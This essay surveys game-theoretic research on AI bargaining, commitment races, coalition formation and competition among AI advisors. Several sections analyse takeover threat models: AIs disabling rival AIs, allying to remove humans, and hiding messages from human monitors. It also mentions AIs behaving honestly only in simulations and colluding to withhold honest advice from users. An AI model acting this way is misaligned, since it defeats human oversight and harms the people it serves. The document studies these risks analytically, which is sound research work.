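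Simulation also has to be accurate. The other side might share fake code, or change the code after sharing it. An AI that could tell a simulation from the real situation might be honest only in the simulation. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to prevent as AIs grow more capable, so humans would have the most trouble checking the most capable AIs, which are the ones they most need to check.

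### The race to commit first

Programs that cooperate only if the other player does can solve the prisoner's dilemma because both players want to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes this problem from bargaining, where the players want different efficient outcomes. In Chicken, for example, each AI wants to be the one that seizes the block.

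The first AI to commit visibly to seizing gets 1 and leaves the other to yield, so both want to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about consequences may commit as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. If news of each commitment takes time to arrive, both AIs may commit to seizing before either learns of the other's commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the same problem in a negotiation, where two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource and find out too late that the demands add up to 120%.

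Committing blindly can still be a reasonable gamble. Suppose an AI thinks there is a probability q that its rival has already committed to seizing, and that the rival will otherwise hold back. If the AI commits, its expected payoff is (1 − q) − 10q. If it holds back, its expected payoff is −q. Committing is better whenever q is below 10%. Two AIs that each put the risk at 5% would both commit, and each would lose 10.

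More computing power doesn't guarantee that an AI will win this race. It can help the AI commit sooner or prove to others that its commitment is real, but using it to predict a rival can backfire, as it did for the simulating AI in Chicken, because the weaker AI can then influence what the stronger one predicts. An AI too simple to make predictions is immune to this kind of pressure, as was the one-state automaton that always seized the block.

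The strong AI could refuse to look until it has made its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* relied on this defence, but in April 2025 its author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. Its method for stopping a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster may survive. A more basic problem is that refusing to look discourages the weak AI from committing only if the weak AI believes the strong one is not looking. If neither looks, they may still clash. Extra computing power therefore helps most when the strong AI can use it in secret, or can prove that it has not used it.

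### Bargaining before the bargaining begins

Chicken reduces all this to one move. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes a longer process with two phases. The bargaining phase starts once each of two agents, Alice and Bob, knows which program the other has committed to. The programs then state their demands and what they will do if talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource. If not, each takes its outside option, which may mean leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

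A program's demands can depend on the other program. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in. Otherwise, it might insist on at least half and fight if Bob refuses.

Most of the strategy comes before both programs are fixed and known. At any moment in this first phase, an agent has three options.

- **Commit.** The commitment may be partial. Alice might rule out accepting less than half, or leave her later decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, and choose the rest of her program once she knows more.
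- **Open or close an information channel.** This could be a trusted server that shows what the other agent has committed to.
- **Prepare.** An agent can think about its strategy, or develop better ways to make and verify commitments.

Closing a channel can be useful if Alice needs time before she can commit to a sophisticated program. Bob might meanwhile commit to a high demand, but only if he expects her to see it and adapt. By closing her channel, Alice shows him that he cannot influence her. But Bob may do the same, and they could then make incompatible demands.

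The model does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, for reasons DiGiovanni gives in a follow-up essay, *Taboo "equilibrium"*. Reaching a Nash equilibrium normally requires accurate beliefs about what the other agent will do. But Bob may have reason not to learn about Alice's program. If he looks at it before he commits, he probably intends to adapt to her demands, so she has an incentive to write a program that demands more from anyone who looks.

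Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units. If Bob looks first, Alice's program leaves him 30. If he demands 50 without looking, he gets 50 if Alice's demand is compatible and 10 if they clash. Not looking is therefore better for him if he thinks the chance of compatibility is above one half. Bob could instead submit a program that lowers its demand whenever there would be a clash, but Alice can write a program that demands more from programs like that.

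One objection is that rational agents would learn to predict each other from past behaviour. DiGiovanni replies that Alice may have seen Bob only in situations with lower stakes, and that Bob's beliefs may have changed since. Another objection is that rational agents all reason alike, so each could predict the others by examining its own thinking. DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that rational agents fall into several clusters and can predict only others in their own cluster.

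These replies show that equilibrium is not guaranteed. But without assuming equilibrium, many outcomes are consistent with some set of beliefs. DiGiovanni proposes studying which beliefs agents would plausibly hold, and the model will not predict who gets what until somebody does this.

He also lists several simplifications.

- Only two agents interact at a time, so the model leaves out the effects of reputation.
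- Agents make only fully credible commitments.
- Neither agent has private information.
- The model leaves out the strategic choices of the AIs' human developers.

DiGiovanni says none of these is trivial, but he does not expect imperfect credibility or private information to change much about the most promising remedies. That expectation needs support, because private information is one of the standard explanations for war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, an earlier paper by DiGiovanni and Clifton, addresses private information between agents that can read each other's code. The 2026 model lets agents' abilities differ and change over time, but DiGiovanni does not derive who gains when one agent can commit or verify better than the other.

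### Safe Pareto improvements

DiGiovanni's remedy is the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. The agents do not have to agree on what a fair deal is, or on who would have won without a deal.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on a version of Chicken with different payoffs. Each player can dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never concede without compensation, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, so the first player could use part of its payoff to compensate the second.

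Before playing, the two agree to treat "dare" and "swerve" only as tokens, and they bind themselves to carry out a particular result for each combination. Each then secretly writes one down.

| First player | Second player | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare | Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve | Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

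If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second actually swerves and the first gives it 3 of the 8 units, keeping 5. If both write "dare", they use a joint lottery: both actually dare with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. Each gets −2 on average.

Every payoff under the agreement is half the original plus 2.5, so the incentives stay the same. In both games, a player should dare if it thinks the probability that the other will dare is below 1/6. If the players make the same choices they would have made without the agreement, each does at least as well as before in every row. A simpler deal that gave each of them 4 might fail, because a player who expects to win the original game expects to get 5 from it.

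The argument depends on players treating games with the same structure alike, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states as a formal assumption. This assumption seems reasonable for ideal reasoners, but an agent that mainly fears the worst outcome might dare more often when the worst payoff is −2 instead of −9.

In other versions, two sides that would otherwise go to war could agree to accept the result of a simulated war, or of a lottery with the same odds. An AI could also give its successor a surrogate goal, an extra goal that the AI itself does not care about. If an enemy carries out a threat against the surrogate goal, the AI's original goal is not harmed.

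None of these changes improves the weaker side's bargaining position. If the stronger side would win a war over 100 units with probability 0.99, a lottery with the same odds spares the weaker side the destruction of war but still leaves it only 1 unit on average.

### Whether each side would agree

The main objection is that an agent may refuse an improvement that would benefit everyone, because it fears that others will bargain harder once conflict is less harmful. Suppose an agreement raised the payoffs for mutual daring from −9 to −2 and left the other payoffs in the table unchanged. A player would then dare if it thought the other's chance of daring was below 2/5, rather than below 1/6, so clashes could become more common even though each did less harm.

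DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, try to answer this objection with programs that renegotiate. In their example, two AIs schedule a meeting for their owners, A and B. The first slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the AIs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each AI has a default program, which might insist on its owner's favourite slot. A renegotiating program first works out what the two defaults would do. If the defaults would clash and both programs propose the same improvement, such as the third slot, the AIs carry it out. Otherwise, each AI follows its default.

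A rival that demanded more because it was facing a renegotiating program would lose the chance to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player is willing to renegotiate at least up to the point where it gets its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. Here that payoff is 1, the same as an owner would get by giving in completely. The guarantee rules out the worst result of a clash but doesn't ensure a payoff above 1.

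One assumption is that nobody punishes an agent for being willing to renegotiate. If two programs fail to renegotiate with each other, each must treat the other as if it had only its default. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and his colleagues did this work, now lists this assumption among those it wants to test. It could fail if an agent that distrusts detailed information about its rivals looks only at whether they use safe Pareto improvements, and demands more from those that do. The proof also requires agents to commit independently and to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. A weak agent that cannot verify this has reason to refuse even a genuine offer.

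Agents may also insist on different improvements, and would then have to bargain over which one to use. And they may lose the option of using one before they understand it. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but worries that earlier decisions could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

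## Theory: which coalitions form when members differ in power

DiGiovanni's model lets only two agents bargain at a time. When there are three agents, each must also choose whom to side with. In most of the models below, capability means power in a fight. Each agent's power is a single number, and an alliance's power is the sum of its members' power.

### Why the strongest can be the least wanted ally

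Suppose three agents have powers of 4, 3 and 2, so any two of them can defeat the third. The sociologist Theodore Caplow argued in *A Theory of Coalitions in the Triad* (1956) that the strongest agent may end up alone, even though it looks like the best ally. He assumed that everyone wants to control as many others as possible, and that a stronger agent controls a weaker one even when they are allies.

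The middle agent then prefers to ally with the weakest, because it would control both its ally and the agent they defeat. If it joined the strongest, the two would control the weakest, but the strongest would also control the middle agent. The weakest would be the junior partner in either alliance, so it accepts either. Caplow therefore predicted that the weakest would ally with one of the other two, but did not predict which.

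Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, quantified this by dividing power according to how many others each agent controls. In a winning pair of unequal agents, the senior partner controls two agents and the junior partner one, so they get 2/3 and 1/3. The middle agent therefore gets 1/3 with the strongest and 2/3 with the weakest. If the strongest and the middle agent formed a pair, the middle agent and the weakest would both gain if the middle agent left to join the weakest. Caplow's predictions for other distributions of power follow, with sample numbers.

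| Powers | Predicted coalition |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Any pair |
| 3, 2, 2 | The two weaker agents |
| 2, 2, 1 | The weakest with either of the others |
| 4, 3, 2 | The weakest with either of the others |
| 4, 2, 2 | The strongest with either of the others |
| 5, 2, 2 | None |

If two rivals have 2 units each, an agent with 3 units ends up alone. With 4 it can choose its partner, because its rivals together can only match it, and with 5 it needs no partner. By the Shapley value, agents with 4, 3 and 2 units would have equal power, like the three largest parties in Serrano's parliament. Caplow reached a different answer because he considered what happens inside the coalition. But he assumed that a junior partner accepts being controlled, which is less plausible if the senior partner can destroy it.

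### The three-way duel

A weak agent can also do well when nobody forms an alliance. Suppose three duellists take turns shooting, in an order drawn by lot, until only one is alive. The best shot always hits, the second-best hits 80% of the time, and the worst hits half the time. Anyone may miss on purpose.

In a three-way duel where players take turns shooting, the two more accurate players aim at each other, because each would rather face the least accurate player in the final duel. The least accurate player fires into the air until one of the other two is dead. It then gets the first shot in the final duel, whereas if it had killed one of them itself, the survivor would shoot first.

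The best shot beats the second-best if it shoots first, or if its rival shoots first and misses, so its chance of winning is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/5 = 3/5. The worst shot then duels the winner. It wins half the time against the best shot and 5/9 of the time against the second-best, so its overall chance of survival is 3/5 × 1/2 + 2/5 × 5/9, or about 52%. The best shot survives 30% of the time and the second-best about 18%.

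The exact odds depend on the rules. If all three fire at once in each round and aim at their most dangerous opponent, the worst shot survives 90% of the time. The two better shots could both improve their odds by killing the worst one first, but each would have to trust the other not to shoot them instead. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) points out that three sufficiently good shots may all hold their fire, because whoever kills one opponent becomes the target of the other.

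### Coalitions that outlast their own victory

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, studies alliances whose members might betray one another. They had in mind the rulers of a dictatorship, where no court can enforce a promise.

In the simplest version of the model, a coalition is winning if it has more than half the total power of everyone still in the game. It can then remove the others for good, and its members face the same situation among themselves. When nobody wants to remove anyone else, the survivors share a prize in proportion to their power. Each agent therefore wants above all to be in the final coalition, and secondly for that coalition to have as little total power as possible, since this makes the agent's own share larger.

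A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it is both self-enforcing and winning against the rest of the coalition. Because the definition refers to itself, we apply it to the smallest groups first. One agent alone is always self-enforcing. Once we know which pairs are self-enforcing, we can check groups of three, and so on. The final coalition is the winning, self-enforcing group with the least total power. If no smaller group qualifies, everyone stays.

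Suppose A, B, C and D have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a winning coalition needs more than 11.

- **Pairs.** No pair is self-enforcing, because the stronger member has more than half of the pair's power and can remove the weaker.
- **Groups of three with D.** None of these is self-enforcing either. D has 10, and its two partners together have 7, 8 or 9, so D could remove them both.
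- **A, B and C.** This group has 12 units, and no member has more than 6. Any two members could remove the third, but the weaker of the two would be the next to go, so it refuses. The group is self-enforcing.

A, B and C have a combined power of more than 11, so they remove D and get 25%, 33% and 42% of the prize. D gets nothing, although it has twice the power of any other agent. Each of the others would win with D as its ally, but D could then remove it.

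If D has 13 units, it alone has more than half of the total of 25, so it removes A, B and C and keeps the whole prize. If D has exactly 12 units, the same as the other three combined, neither side can beat the other and all four stay.

The other three agents therefore exclude D at any power between 5 and 12 units, and D takes the whole prize above that. With only 2 units, D would get 22% of the prize, because A, B and D would then form the self-enforcing coalition with the least total power (9 units out of 14) and remove C. A strong agent thus has a reason to give up power if it can prove that it has done so. Polborn and Polborn cite an extension of the model by Fan (2019), in which agents can destroy some of their own power to make their alliances credible.

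Distrust can also protect every agent. With powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3, the three weaker agents have a combined power of 21, enough to remove the strongest. But the agent with 11 could then remove the other two, so those two refuse to join it. No agent will help the strongest either, because it would have a majority once any one of the others was gone. All four therefore stay, although the strongest has almost half the total power.

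### When the stronger side only probably wins

These results assume that the larger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn made the outcome of a fight uncertain in a model with three agents. An attacking side with power a beats a defending side with power d with probability

a^r / (a^r + d^r).

When r is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the power involved. As r increases, the stronger side's chance rises until it almost always wins. An agent may also attack without first finding an ally, in which case the third agent chooses whether to join a side or stay out.

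If A, B and C again have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and r is 2, B and C can attack A together and win 90% of the time. B knows that C, which is stronger, will then turn on it, and that it will win that second fight only 39% of the time. B still joins the attack because its chance of ending up with everything is 0.9 × 0.39, or 35%, slightly more than its peaceful share of 33%. C's chance is 55%, against a peaceful share of 42%.

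If r is 5, B would probably lose that second fight, so it refuses to ally with C and does better by attacking C alone. A would have preferred peace, which gives it 25%. Once the fighting has begun, though, A has a 16% chance of ending up with everything if it joins B, 10% if it stays out and 7% if it helps C, so it joins B. The two beat C 84% of the time, B usually defeats A afterwards, and B ends up with everything 68% of the time. The coalition of 3, 4 and 5 was self-enforcing in the earlier model because agents could start a conflict only by agreeing to it.

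Polborn and Polborn found no stable division of power among three agents for most values of r. Stable divisions required intermediate values of r and large differences between all three agents. Their historical example is the Soviet leadership after 1924. Stalin joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then sided with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally turned on Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky.

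### What binding agreements change

If A, B, C and D could make binding promises, D would no longer be too dangerous to join. But that alone would not get D into the coalition if shares stayed proportional to power, because A would get 3/13 of the prize (23%) with D and 25% with B and C.

If the agents can also bargain over shares, D can offer A a third of the prize and keep two thirds. B and C might reply by offering A 40% and keeping 30% each. D could then offer B 35%, and the bidding could continue indefinitely. Under any division, some group that could win would do better by breaking away, so the core is empty. The Shapley value gives D half the prize and the others a sixth each. D would get nothing without binding agreements, so it gains most from institutions that enforce them.

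Binding agreements can also destroy a stable coalition. After A, B and C have removed D, A and B could bind themselves to each other and remove C, which would raise A's share from 25% to 43% and B's from 33% to 57%. If C expects this, it will help remove D only if all three bind themselves to each other beforehand.

### Whether everyone joins

Coalition members who can bind themselves may also prefer to admit everyone if cooperation creates enough value. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) studies agents who repeatedly sign and cancel agreements. In this model, nobody can seize anything, and agents differ only in their payoffs and in the share they can negotiate. Groups that have already signed an agreement can sign a larger one together, as when two linked carbon markets join a third. The members of each new agreement divide the surplus it creates compared with the situation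 without it.

The order of signing therefore affects who gets what. Suppose three agents with equal bargaining weights get 10 units each on their own, any pair can get 32, and all three together can get 60. If all three sign at once, they divide a surplus of 30 and get 20 each. If two of them sign first, they divide a surplus of 12 and get 16 each. When the third joins, the three agents' total rises from 42 to 60 and each gains another 6, so the first two end up with 22 each and the third with 16. All three gain from full cooperation, but any two of them get more if they sign with each other before the third joins.

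In other cases a member can gain by joining late. In one of Heitzig's examples, four firms can form a cartel. The least efficient firm earns 2.28 if nobody cooperates and 4.31 if all four sign together. It earns 4.33 if the other three sign without it, and 4.97 if it joins them afterwards. The firm delays the full cartel by holding out, but does not prevent it.

Heitzig proves that once an agreement covering everyone has formed, nobody cancels it. An agent that would gain by cancelling it would have gained by cancelling a smaller agreement one step earlier, and so would not have signed. This argument relies on an unusual exit rule, under which cancelling an agreement ends it for all its members, along with every larger agreement built on it. The model does not cover cases where one agent leaves and the others keep their agreement.

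Showing that everyone will join in the first place is harder. They do if there are only three agents (subject to a technical condition about ties), if the agents are impatient enough, or if every agent prefers every agreement that includes everyone to every arrangement that does not. With four or more patient agents, the agents might instead form and dissolve smaller coalitions forever. Heitzig rules out cycles that follow a fixed schedule but not random ones. A search through several hundred sets of parameters in each of two economic models with four agents found no cycles.

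Patience makes agreement harder because it reduces the loss from delay. Suppose the group loses 20 units in each period it stays apart. If agents count each period's payoff half as much as the one before, one more period apart lowers their long-run average payoff by 10 units. If they discount by only 0.1% per period, it lowers the average by 0.02 units, so they lose almost nothing by waiting for better terms. AI agents that negotiate in seconds are in the second case because so little time passes between offers.

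Members can solve this problem by changing how they divide the surplus. Under the original rule, they divide the change in their current income. They can instead divide the change in everything they expect to receive from then on. Heitzig shows that nobody then ever gains by cancelling an agreement, provided every agreement benefits its signatories as a group in the long run. With n agents, everyone joins in at most n − 1 steps, so four agents need at most three. This holds however patient the agents are, and whether or not a single member can cancel an agreement.

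### Advice for artificial agents

Heitzig recommends that negotiating software agents divide long-term gains instead of current ones, and that their agreements end only with the consent of everyone bound by them. Countries can rarely accept the consent requirement. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, lets any party withdraw. Software agents could come close to meeting the requirement by placing collateral in escrow, posting bonds they lose if they leave, or letting a shared protocol carry out the agreement.

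Without such measures, an AI can stop complying. Heitzig could not resolve the case that combines fast negotiation, free exit and the division of current income, and this combination may well be the default for AI agents.

The recommendations come with the warning that the model has no mistakes, private information or changes in circumstances, so an agreement that nobody can leave never becomes a trap. The model also counts only the members' payoffs, so a coalition of all the AIs in a market might be efficient for them but a cartel to everyone else. Finally, it assumes that all agents share a correct forecast of how the process will unfold, which Heitzig considers a more serious problem for independently designed AIs than for diplomats. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped substantially with the proofs and the code, and Heitzig reports checking all the proofs.

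### Applying the power models to AI agents

The model of Acemoglu and colleagues fits AI agents less well than it fits a junta, because it takes each agent's power and the list of agents as given. Even a small change in either can change the members of the coalition of A, B and C, which had 12 units of power against D's 10.

The agents may not know one another's power. If D secretly has 13 units, the others will attack and lose everything. If D has 10 but can convince them that it has 13, they will leave it alone, so D has an incentive to bluff.

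A coalition's power may also differ from the sum of its members' powers. If A, B and C lose more than a sixth of their combined power through poor coordination, they have less than 10 units and D defeats them. Copies of one model might lose little this way, and systems from rival developers much more. Allies can also be worth more than the sum of their powers, like the coordinated pair in Neyman's example.

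New agents can appear at any time, and even a weak one can break up a stable coalition. Suppose A, B and C have removed D, and a developer then releases a weak AI with 2 units. The newcomer, A and B together have 9 of the 14 units, and none of them can dominate the other two. They therefore remove C, the strongest member of the old coalition.

Copying makes such changes faster. Suppose D is still in the game and C doubles its power to 10 by running a copy of itself, with the same goals, on new hardware. C and D now have equal power, so neither has more than half of their combined total and neither can remove the other. They form a self-enforcing pair and exclude A and B. Copying also undermines the assumption that removal is permanent, because an excluded AI with a hidden backup could return.

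A coalition can break up when one member gains power, and the expectation of such a gain can stop it from forming. The coalition of A, B and C is stable only while C has no more than 7 units of power, the combined power of A and B. If C grows from 5 to 8 units after the three have removed D, it can remove A and B too.

If everyone knows in advance that C will grow to 8, A and B refuse to help remove D, because C would remove them next. If they wait, the powers become 3, 4, 8 and 10, and the winning self-enforcing coalition with the least total power is A, C and D. The shares compare as follows with those in the original case, where C stays at 5.

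| Agent | Share if C stays at 5 | Share if C will grow to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 14% |
| B | 33% | 0% |
| C | 42% | 38% |
| D | 0% | 48% |

Only D gains from C's growth. C gets less, because it loses its weak allies and has to share with a strong one. This is Powell's commitment problem with more than two parties. If C could prove that it would never exceed 7 units, A and B could safely help it remove D. At that limit, A would get 21% of the prize, B 29% and C 50%, so all three would do better than if C grew to 8.

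## Theory: whether AIs would ally with each other or with humans

Coalition models start from a list of agents who can already fight or bargain. But if the first powerful AI can disable every later one before that AI is ready, humans will face a single AI and the question of alliances will not arise. In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to work out under what conditions this would happen. They consider AIs that seek power, plan strategically and can improve themselves. Their models represent an AI's capability by how quickly it can prepare an attack or a defence.

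### When the first AI can eliminate the second

Suppose a second AI starts some time after the first, and both need equally long to become able to act. The first then prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, while the second prepares a defence that would make it safe for good. The first AI wins if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

With a lag of 60 days, an attack that takes 6 days and a defence that takes 3, the first AI can strike on day 6, and the second cannot be safe before day 63. If the lag is 15 days and the attack takes 30, while the defence still takes 3, the second AI is safe on day 18, twelve days before the attack is ready. With those attack and defence times, the first AI would need a lag of more than 27 days to win.

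Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as normally distributed, with a standard deviation between 1 and 3. The first AI then almost certainly wins in the first case and has about a 0.3% chance of winning in the second. The second figure depends on the standard deviations being this small. If the lag had a standard deviation of 15 days instead of 3, the first AI's chance would be about 22%.

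The inequality favours the attacker, who wins if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think both conditions are fairly likely. Their evidence on defence comes from cybersecurity, where small investments seem to help attackers more than defenders. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds one at random. The defender has only a one in ten chance of fixing the flaw that the attacker found. If the defender finds nine of the ten flaws, most attacks fail, so the balance may shift towards defence as both sides invest more. The lag should be shorter if many developers are building similar systems, and longer if capabilities advance in sudden jumps.

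The time both AIs need to become able to act cancels out of the inequality, so how fast AIs improve during that period makes no difference in this model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that speed matters, because if progress is slow at first and then very fast, a leader with a six-month head start could finish before its rival reaches the fast stage. The model leaves this out because an attack on an undefended AI always works, however strong the two sides are.

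### When defending is the better choice

An AI that could win may still prefer not to attack. Suppose victory is worth 100 to it, leaving its rival alone is worth 60, and a failed attack is worth 40. It should attack if its chance of success is above one third. If the rival would retaliate or stop trading with it, so that a failed attack was worth −100, it would need a chance of more than 80%. If a failed attack left it no worse off than leaving the rival alone, any chance of success would be enough.

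An AI also gains more from defending first when it is less sure that it is ahead. In the case with a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, an AI that came second will be safe on day 18 if it defends. If it prepares an attack instead, it will be ready on day 45, but a hostile leader would have destroyed it on day 30.

Having more AIs has a similar effect. An attacker that wants to be the only survivor has to beat every rival. If it has a 90% chance against each, and the results are independent, it has a 66% chance of beating all four of four rivals and a 35% chance of beating all ten of ten. It must also divide its resources among more attacks, and more rivals might attack it.

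Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making AIs less certain of one another's abilities. This is nearly the opposite of Goldstein's advice on war between humans and AIs, which was to measure capabilities better. The recommendations differ because knowing the odds helps two sides find a deal, but the lag model assumes that AIs cannot make deals. Under that assumption, the leader mainly learns from the odds that it is safe to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the assumption with the commitment problem, though they accept that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep a bargain.

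The version with many AIs also leaves out alliances. Each AI decides on its own whether to attack all the others, so four AIs cannot join together against a fifth or against humans.

### Whether several AIs are safer for humans than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humans would be safer with several AIs than with one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If only one AI survives, humans have a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on the human side.

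How much this helps depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect humans. With ten equally powerful AIs, there is a 65% chance that at least one is aligned, but only about one chance in 7,000 that most of them are. Having ten AIs is therefore much safer than having one if a single aligned AI is enough, and much more dangerous if it takes a majority. The calculation also assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If developers all use similar training methods and make the same mistake, having ten AIs is little better than having one.

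Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recognise that humans could be casualties of a long war between AIs. They think having several AIs is safer only if such wars are rare.

They also argue that humans could have influence as members of a coalition even if most of the AIs were misaligned, much as small states have influence in alliances. The theory of self-enforcing coalitions gives this some support. Suppose two AIs have 48 and 47 units of power and humans have 5. All three stay in the coalition, because the weaker partner in any alliance against the third would be eliminated next and so has reason to refuse.

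But this protection comes only from distrust between the AIs. If each had 47.5 units, neither could remove the other, and they could safely remove humans together. Two unequal AIs could do the same if they could make binding promises to each other.

### The case for an alliance against humans

Some people hope to control misaligned AIs by playing them off against one another, for example by having one AI report on another. AIs that do not share human goals probably do not share each other's goals either, so they would have no loyalty to keep them from informing on each other. The opposing argument is that AIs could ally without loyalty, because they can negotiate with one another much better than with humans.

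Suppose humans hold 60 units of resources and two AIs, A and B, hold 20 each. Any two of the three can defeat the third and take everything. B offers A 50 units to join it against humans. Humans offer A 51 to join them against B, B raises its offer to 52, and so on. The core of this game is empty, so no offer is final. If the AIs can exchange thousands of messages between two meetings with humans, B will learn of each human offer and beat it before humans can respond.

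AIs might also be better at making promises that others believe. They could read each other's code, or they could jointly build a successor whose goals are a weighted average of their own and give it their resources. Humans who could not check the successor's goals could not safely join. Very capable AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices without communicating. If humans monitored their conversations, the AIs could hide messages in ordinary text.

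Critics of this argument reply that it considers only AIs with no concern for humans. AIs that care about humans to some extent would have human interests as an obvious basis for a coalition. The rest might form a coalition in response, but they would share only an enemy, like the Axis powers in the Second World War, and could expect to fight one another after winning.

Both sides appeal to colonial history. European powers that hated each other still subjugated many of the same peoples. But they also often fought one another, and Native American peoples allied with the British, French or Dutch, with very different results. Rivalry among the strong can give the weak a choice of allies, but there is little reason in this history to expect the weak to end up better off than before the strong arrived.

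The two sides disagree partly about the AIs themselves, because the reply requires a substantial share of them to be partly aligned. They also disagree about communication. Agents that keep memories and send each other messages can negotiate, but a system that forgets each request after answering it has no opportunity to. The AIs' advantage in communication therefore depends on which kind developers deploy.

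The ability to verify commitments may matter more. Suppose A thinks B would keep a promise with probability 0.6 and humans would keep one with probability 0.9. B's offer of 52 units is then worth about 31 to A, and humans can match it by offering 35. If the AIs can read each other's code and humans can offer no comparable proof, B has the advantage instead. If AIs cannot trust one another, they are more likely to fight each other, but they will also find it harder to combine against humans. Anyone who predicts that they will do both has to explain how they could trust each other for long enough to win. One explanation is that the allies are nearly equal in power, so neither expects the other to overpower it.

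The last disagreement is about what humans can offer. A few data centres are of little use to an AI that expects to divide a galaxy with its peers, but may be very attractive to one that expects its developers to replace it next year.

### Competition among AIs that advise people

Humans might benefit from rivalry between AIs without allying with any of them. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user who consults AIs before making a decision. Each AI has information the user lacks and tries to influence her decision. In the simplest version of the model, each developer first fixes how its AI will respond in every conversation. The user then tests all the AIs and relies on the one that serves her best.

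The central condition is that the AIs' goals surround the user's goal. Write u for the user's payoff and U₁ to Uₖ for the payoffs of the k AIs. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action the user might take and every state of the world. In other words, some weighted average of the AIs' goals matches the user's goal to within a small error, ε, even if no single AI comes close.

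Collina and colleagues illustrate this with medical AIs that care about patients but also favour their sponsors' drugs. Suppose a patient gains 70 from the more suitable of two drugs and 65 from the other, and drug 2 is more suitable for 60% of patients. Each AI's payoff is the patient's gain plus a bonus if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The bonus is 10 for AI 1, whose sponsor makes drug 1, and 30 for AI 2, whose sponsor makes drug 2. If we give AI 1 a weight of 3/4 and AI 2 a weight of 1/4, each bonus contributes 7.5 points. The weighted average of the AIs' payoffs is then the patient's gain plus 7.5, whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the condition holds exactly.

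A doctor who learns nothing from the AIs will prescribe drug 2 to everyone. The average payoffs compare as follows.

| | Honest advice | Drug 2 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 70 | 68 |
| AI 1 | 74 | 68 |
| AI 2 | 88 | 98 |

AI 2 prefers that the doctor remain ignorant. But this is not an equilibrium, because AI 1 can win her business by giving honest advice, which raises its payoff from 68 to 74.

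The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user does worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI. Any of the AIs could then attract her by behaving as an aligned AI would, which would raise her payoff. In equilibrium none of them gains by doing this, so the weighted average of their payoffs cannot rise. But that average moves with the user's payoff, which is a contradiction. When the match is only approximate, with an error of at most ε, the error enters once on each side of the comparison, so in every equilibrium the user gets within 2ε of what an aligned AI would give her.

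Competition removes only the AIs' opposing biases. If the doctor could also prescribe rest, both AIs would be biased against it, and no weighting would cancel that bias. An interest that all misaligned AIs share, such as taking resources from humans, would violate the condition in the same way, even if the AIs never cooperated.

Collusion can defeat the guarantee even when the condition holds, because the AIs in a Nash equilibrium may still gain by deviating together. In the example, AI 2 gains 10 if the doctor stays ignorant, while AI 1 loses 6. If payoffs are transferable, AI 2 can transfer 8 points to AI 1 in exchange for withholding its honest advice. AI 1 then gets 76 and AI 2 gets 90, so both do better than under honest competition, while the patients' payoff drops to 68. The AIs would need a way to enforce the transfer. The ability to make binding agreements could prevent a destructive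 war between them, but here it would harm the user.

To test the condition, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then reworded its instructions in 100 ways to create slightly different AIs. The best weighted average of the 100 AIs had about 52% less error in matching the original judgements than the best single AI. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 71%. The unweighted average did badly, and on films it was worse than the best single AI. These results support the idea that a mixture of AIs can be closer to a person's goals than any single AI in it. But the AIs were variants of one model with no stake in the answers, so the tests are weak evidence about rival developers with commercial interests.

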